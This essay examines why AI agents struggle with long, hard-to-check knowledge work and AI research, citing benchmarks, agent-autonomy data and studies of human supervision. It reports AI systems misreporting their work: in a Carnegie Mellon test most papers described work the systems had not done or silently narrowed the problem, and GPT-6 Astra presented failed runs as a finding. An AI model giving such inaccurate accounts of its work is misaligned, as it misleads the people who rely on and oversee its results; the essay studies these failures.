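Employers rarely put everything they want into one prompt. In AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, agents do projects that would take several weeks, working from thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported in June 2026 that the best model, Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the criteria.

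Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that only emerge from combining several sources. If the agent never notices a requirement, an external plan will omit it, and a verifier working from that plan won't check for it.

Progress here also looks slower than on freelance projects. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the criteria on a later version of AA-Briefcase, compared with 61.5% for Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.2's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was more than twice Fable 5.1's.

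An agent can also ask the user for guidance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code stopped, using a sample of 500,000 turns, where a turn is everything the agent does between two messages from the user. In 35% of cases, it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is encouraging, but an agent can't ask about a requirement it doesn't suspect, and Anthropic doesn't know whether Claude Code asked at the right moments.

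### When checking is slow or expensive

According to Greenblatt of Redwood Research, slow feedback is a main reason why the skills behind very large software projects carry over only partly to AI research. An agent whose tests take a minute can check its work 1,440 times a day, but an agent whose experiments take a day gets only one result in that time, unless it can run several at once.

Some parts of AI research are easy to check. If an agent writes a faster version of an experiment from an exact specification, it can compare the results at small scale with those of a slow version known to be correct. Speeding up a full-sized training run is much harder to check, partly because some changes that save time also alter what the model learns.

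In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Russian technology site ixbt.com breaks the results down further by kind of work in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

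| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

The difficulty of checking work explains only some of this. People may discover a mistake in launching a large training run only after using a lot of computing, and Greenblatt points out that it isn't easy to verify whether a training environment is any good. But the lowest rate is for writing software, which people can usually test, so other problems must matter too. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists software quality and experiment planning among the agents' weaknesses, and adds that work that looks finished can need substantial correction. The rates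 are also hard to compare over time, because OpenAI's researchers may have handed over different tasks as the models improved.

### When the task needs a new idea

Greenblatt gave his agents a hard AI research task that required them to improve something people had already optimised well. The results were quick to check, so slow feedback wasn't the main obstacle. He estimates that the agents made as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. On his two large software projects, the same set-up had done 3 to 12 months of useful work.

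The agents spent most of their time on small adjustments instead of looking for a substantial improvement. They were poor at finding good ideas, choosing which to investigate and deciding how much effort to give each. They also wasted time waiting for experiments to finish, which Greenblatt thinks better prompts could partly fix. This was only one task, and he judged the progress himself. Still, it suggests that a good metric isn't enough when small changes can no longer improve it much.

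He had more success with safety research that needed few new ideas. His system could do relatively straightforward tasks that would take a person a day to a few weeks. It often made up for poor choices by being more thorough, which meant doing more low-value work. This is reasonable when the extra work takes few resources, but not when every experiment takes many.

OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, ixbt.com reports. Those working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas, though the models helped carry them out. Researchers on the first stage, pretraining, said they had developed some solutions with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. These accounts rely on memory, and it may be hard to remember which ideas began in a conversation with an agent.

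Agents that carry out a whole research project also report it unreliably. Inc. Russia describes a test by Carnegie Mellon University in which nine AI systems worked on 15 open scientific problems, with powerful computers, internet access and no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who posed the problems. About 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, mostly because they described work the system hadn't done. In 21 cases, the system had narrowed the problem without reporting the change.

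These are failures of honesty and self-checking more than of imagination, and spending more time didn't fix them. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent an average of 19.5 hours on each problem and did poorly, while GPT-6 Astra, which did best, spent a median of 1.3 hours. But GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, including its own, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. The ranking is therefore less trustworthy than the general finding that the reports were unreliable.

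### When quality is a matter of judgement

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with an agent that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. The center adjusted the agent until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human judges' rate, then tested it on two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
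| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the AI judge accepted everything that people accepted, 65% of the work it passed from GPT-5.5 and 56% from Opus 4.8 wasn't good enough. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help a harness choose the better of two versions, but it would be a poor way to decide when the work is finished.

One project shows why this kind of judging is hard. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the model in the right program to see this, and the Center considers operating such programs one of the things agents do worst, so an agent acting as judge tends to share the worker's weaknesses.

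Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged the work of six models by the standards of their employer, Epoch AI. The 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. Even with many examples of the organisation's style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart with too much information to read easily, while Epoch AI's designer made a clean, simple one.

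In a more serious case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The experiment would have passed a test that checked only whether it ran and produced numbers. Someone had to find the 22% suspicious and ask why.

Greenblatt calls this ability "taste" or "judgment", by which he means making good decisions when the right one isn't obvious. In his experience, a lack of it is often the main obstacle in software projects without a full specification. This lack also limits code quality when the specification is exact.

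### When somebody has to set priorities

Greenblatt gave an hour or two of guidance for his large software projects on what to pursue, which metrics to use and what infrastructure to build on. He reused much of it for other tasks, so he spent less time per project.

The agents often worked on the wrong thing and tended to stop before trying any difficult improvement. Greenblatt had to remind them which metrics mattered most, tell them to keep going, and occasionally ask them to clean up their code, although the original instructions already included this. These lapses did little lasting damage because the agents could keep measuring and correcting their work. On a task without good metrics, the same habits could end the project early or send it in the wrong direction.

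In a business, the right priority may have nothing to do with the current plan. After Steve Newman's company lost its largest customer, it spent months deciding what to do, as he describes in Second Thoughts. Tests of the old product would not have shown that the company needed to change course. It settled on processing large amounts of data quickly and cheaply, a minor detail of the original product, and spent several years building on that. The team also had to identify the assumptions behind the new plan and find ways to test them early.

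The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents took on more of every stage of research between January and August, but that high-level planning remained rare. That doesn't prove that agents are bad at it, since researchers may prefer to make these decisions themselves.

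### When an action can't be undone

The case for retries depends on the agent being able to discard a failed attempt. It can undo a faulty edit, but not an email it has sent to a customer. A verifier can check the draft before the agent sends it, but the agent can't use the customer's angry reply as feedback and then retry as if it had never sent the first email.

Few actions seem to be like this. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic classed 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls takes about eight irreversible actions. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is

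$$1-0.99^{8} \approx 8\%$$

A harness could ask a person to approve only those eight actions and let the other 992 go ahead, if it can tell them apart. About 80% of the calls came from agents that already had at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. These figures are rough because Claude classified each call on its own, without seeing everything the customer's software did.

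### How people supervise agents

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%.

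Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners check each step before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, where more goes wrong, and the data can't fully separate the two explanations.

People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 5% were to change the requirements, so users were mostly helping with the original job.

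Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But long unsupervised runs were still rare. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. The leading models have improved a lot since then, so these figures may now be out of date.

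### Where a person's time helps most

People seem to contribute most at the start and end of a job. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only 20% of those about how to carry out the work, such as which files to change.

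Knowing the subject helped with those decisions. Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task at hand rather than their programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can list the rules a bookkeeping script must follow and notice the month-end case it gets wrong.

| Outcome | Novices | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28% to 33% |
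| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% |
| Success with firm evidence after the session ran into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5% to 7% |

These comparisons control for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. Most of the benefit came from a working knowledge of the subject, and full expertise added little more.

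The size of the effect is uncertain. Claude judged expertise partly by what the user asked it to verify, and users who ask for tests are also more likely to leave the firm evidence that the strictest measure requires. The gap in partial success, which doesn't depend on such evidence, is smaller. Anthropic also didn't assign people to tasks at random. Still, the results fit the idea that a person helps most by saying precisely what a correct result must do and recognising when a result falls short.

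By the same reasoning, it is worth spending time on the metric, because an agent may optimise against it for days. Reviewing the plan can also save time, since a missing requirement takes a minute to add before building starts and perhaps hours to add afterwards. At the end, a person can compare the result with what they wanted, including anything they forgot to specify, which the harness cannot check.

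Greenblatt also expects agents to do much better if a person gives them about 15 minutes of tips every so often, for example once a day. Agents often lose sight of the larger aim and make mistakes that would be obvious to someone who knows little about the project. He adds that they aren't especially good at using advice. His figure is a guess, and nobody has yet compared the same long project with and without daily human advice. The nearest experiment is the one described earlier, in which short corrections from a stronger model helped a weaker one more than a detailed plan did.

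### What people and agents produce together

Codex's public code gives some idea of how much engineers can do when they steer agents all day. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors and had three language models estimate how long each accepted change would take an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 2% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2025 produced more than 24 hours of work. A year later, 8% did, and one in four produced at least 12 hours.

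Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work in a day, so if the estimates are right, agents did some of the work on those days. But for a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. The 2% figure also comes from only 101 working days, so it represents about two days above the threshold. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something simpler. The analysis doesn't show how much time the engineers spent steering, so we can't use it to estimate the value of an hour of steering.

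### Will these tasks stay hard to check?

Some researchers think certain tasks are inherently hard to verify. It can take years to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and even peer review often fails to predict it. A company can't turn such a slow result into a quick score for training, and a language-model judge has the same blind spots as the models it grades. Newman argues that large projects need different skills from small ones, which also suggests that some tasks still need human steering. His rough forecast put fully automated software engineering in the 2030s, but it started from a time horizon of about two hours, and METR's estimate had reached about 12 hours by February 2026.

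The opposing view is that "unverifiable" often describes tasks that current models do too badly for a check to be useful. To illustrate this, one researcher asked 12 models released over about three years to reproduce a 2018 experiment. In the experiment, two programs debate which digit an image shows, and a judge that sees only six pixels picks the winner. The researcher wrote 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met.

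Almost every attempt failed overall until GPT-5, and all three attempts with GPT-5.6 succeeded. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, although the ability seemed to appear suddenly when attempts were judged as pass or fail. In 2023, the attempts were so far from correct that a grader would have had little basis for preferring one to another, and the task would have looked impossible to train on.

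This is good evidence that pass-or-fail scores can hide progress. It is weaker evidence about original research, because the 14 requirements could be written from an answer that was already published, and nobody can write such a list for an open question.

The two views lead to different predictions. If the difficulty lies in the tasks, agents should keep improving faster at code and formal mathematics than at choosing research questions, and AI judges should keep overrating new models. People would then spend a growing share of their time setting goals and deciding whether to accept results, since agents would do most of the other work. If the difficulty lies in today's models, partial scores should rise steadily, and the number of fully acceptable results should then jump. AI judges should also agree more closely with people over time, which would let companies use them in training.

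Freelance work has so far followed the second pattern, and its automation rate more than doubled between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Similarly, Hong and colleagues report that Epoch AI has removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. But a client can judge a drawing or a chart the same day. A better grader might predict more accurately whether a research programme will succeed, but it can't remove the wait to find out.

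Greenblatt's position is between the two. He thinks judgement is improving, but substantially more slowly than agents' general abilities. One possible reason is that judgement depends mostly on pretraining, where he puts progress at perhaps a third to a half of the overall rate. In early 2026, he thought agents were at least several years from matching the best human experts at choosing experiments. But a pretraining researcher at OpenAI told the company that, while they still had a better sense than agents of which ideas deserved attention, they weren't at all confident that this would last.

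Neither view deals much with goals that are up to the user. A more capable agent may ask better questions and guess the answers correctly more often, but a client who is undecided between two designs still has to choose one.
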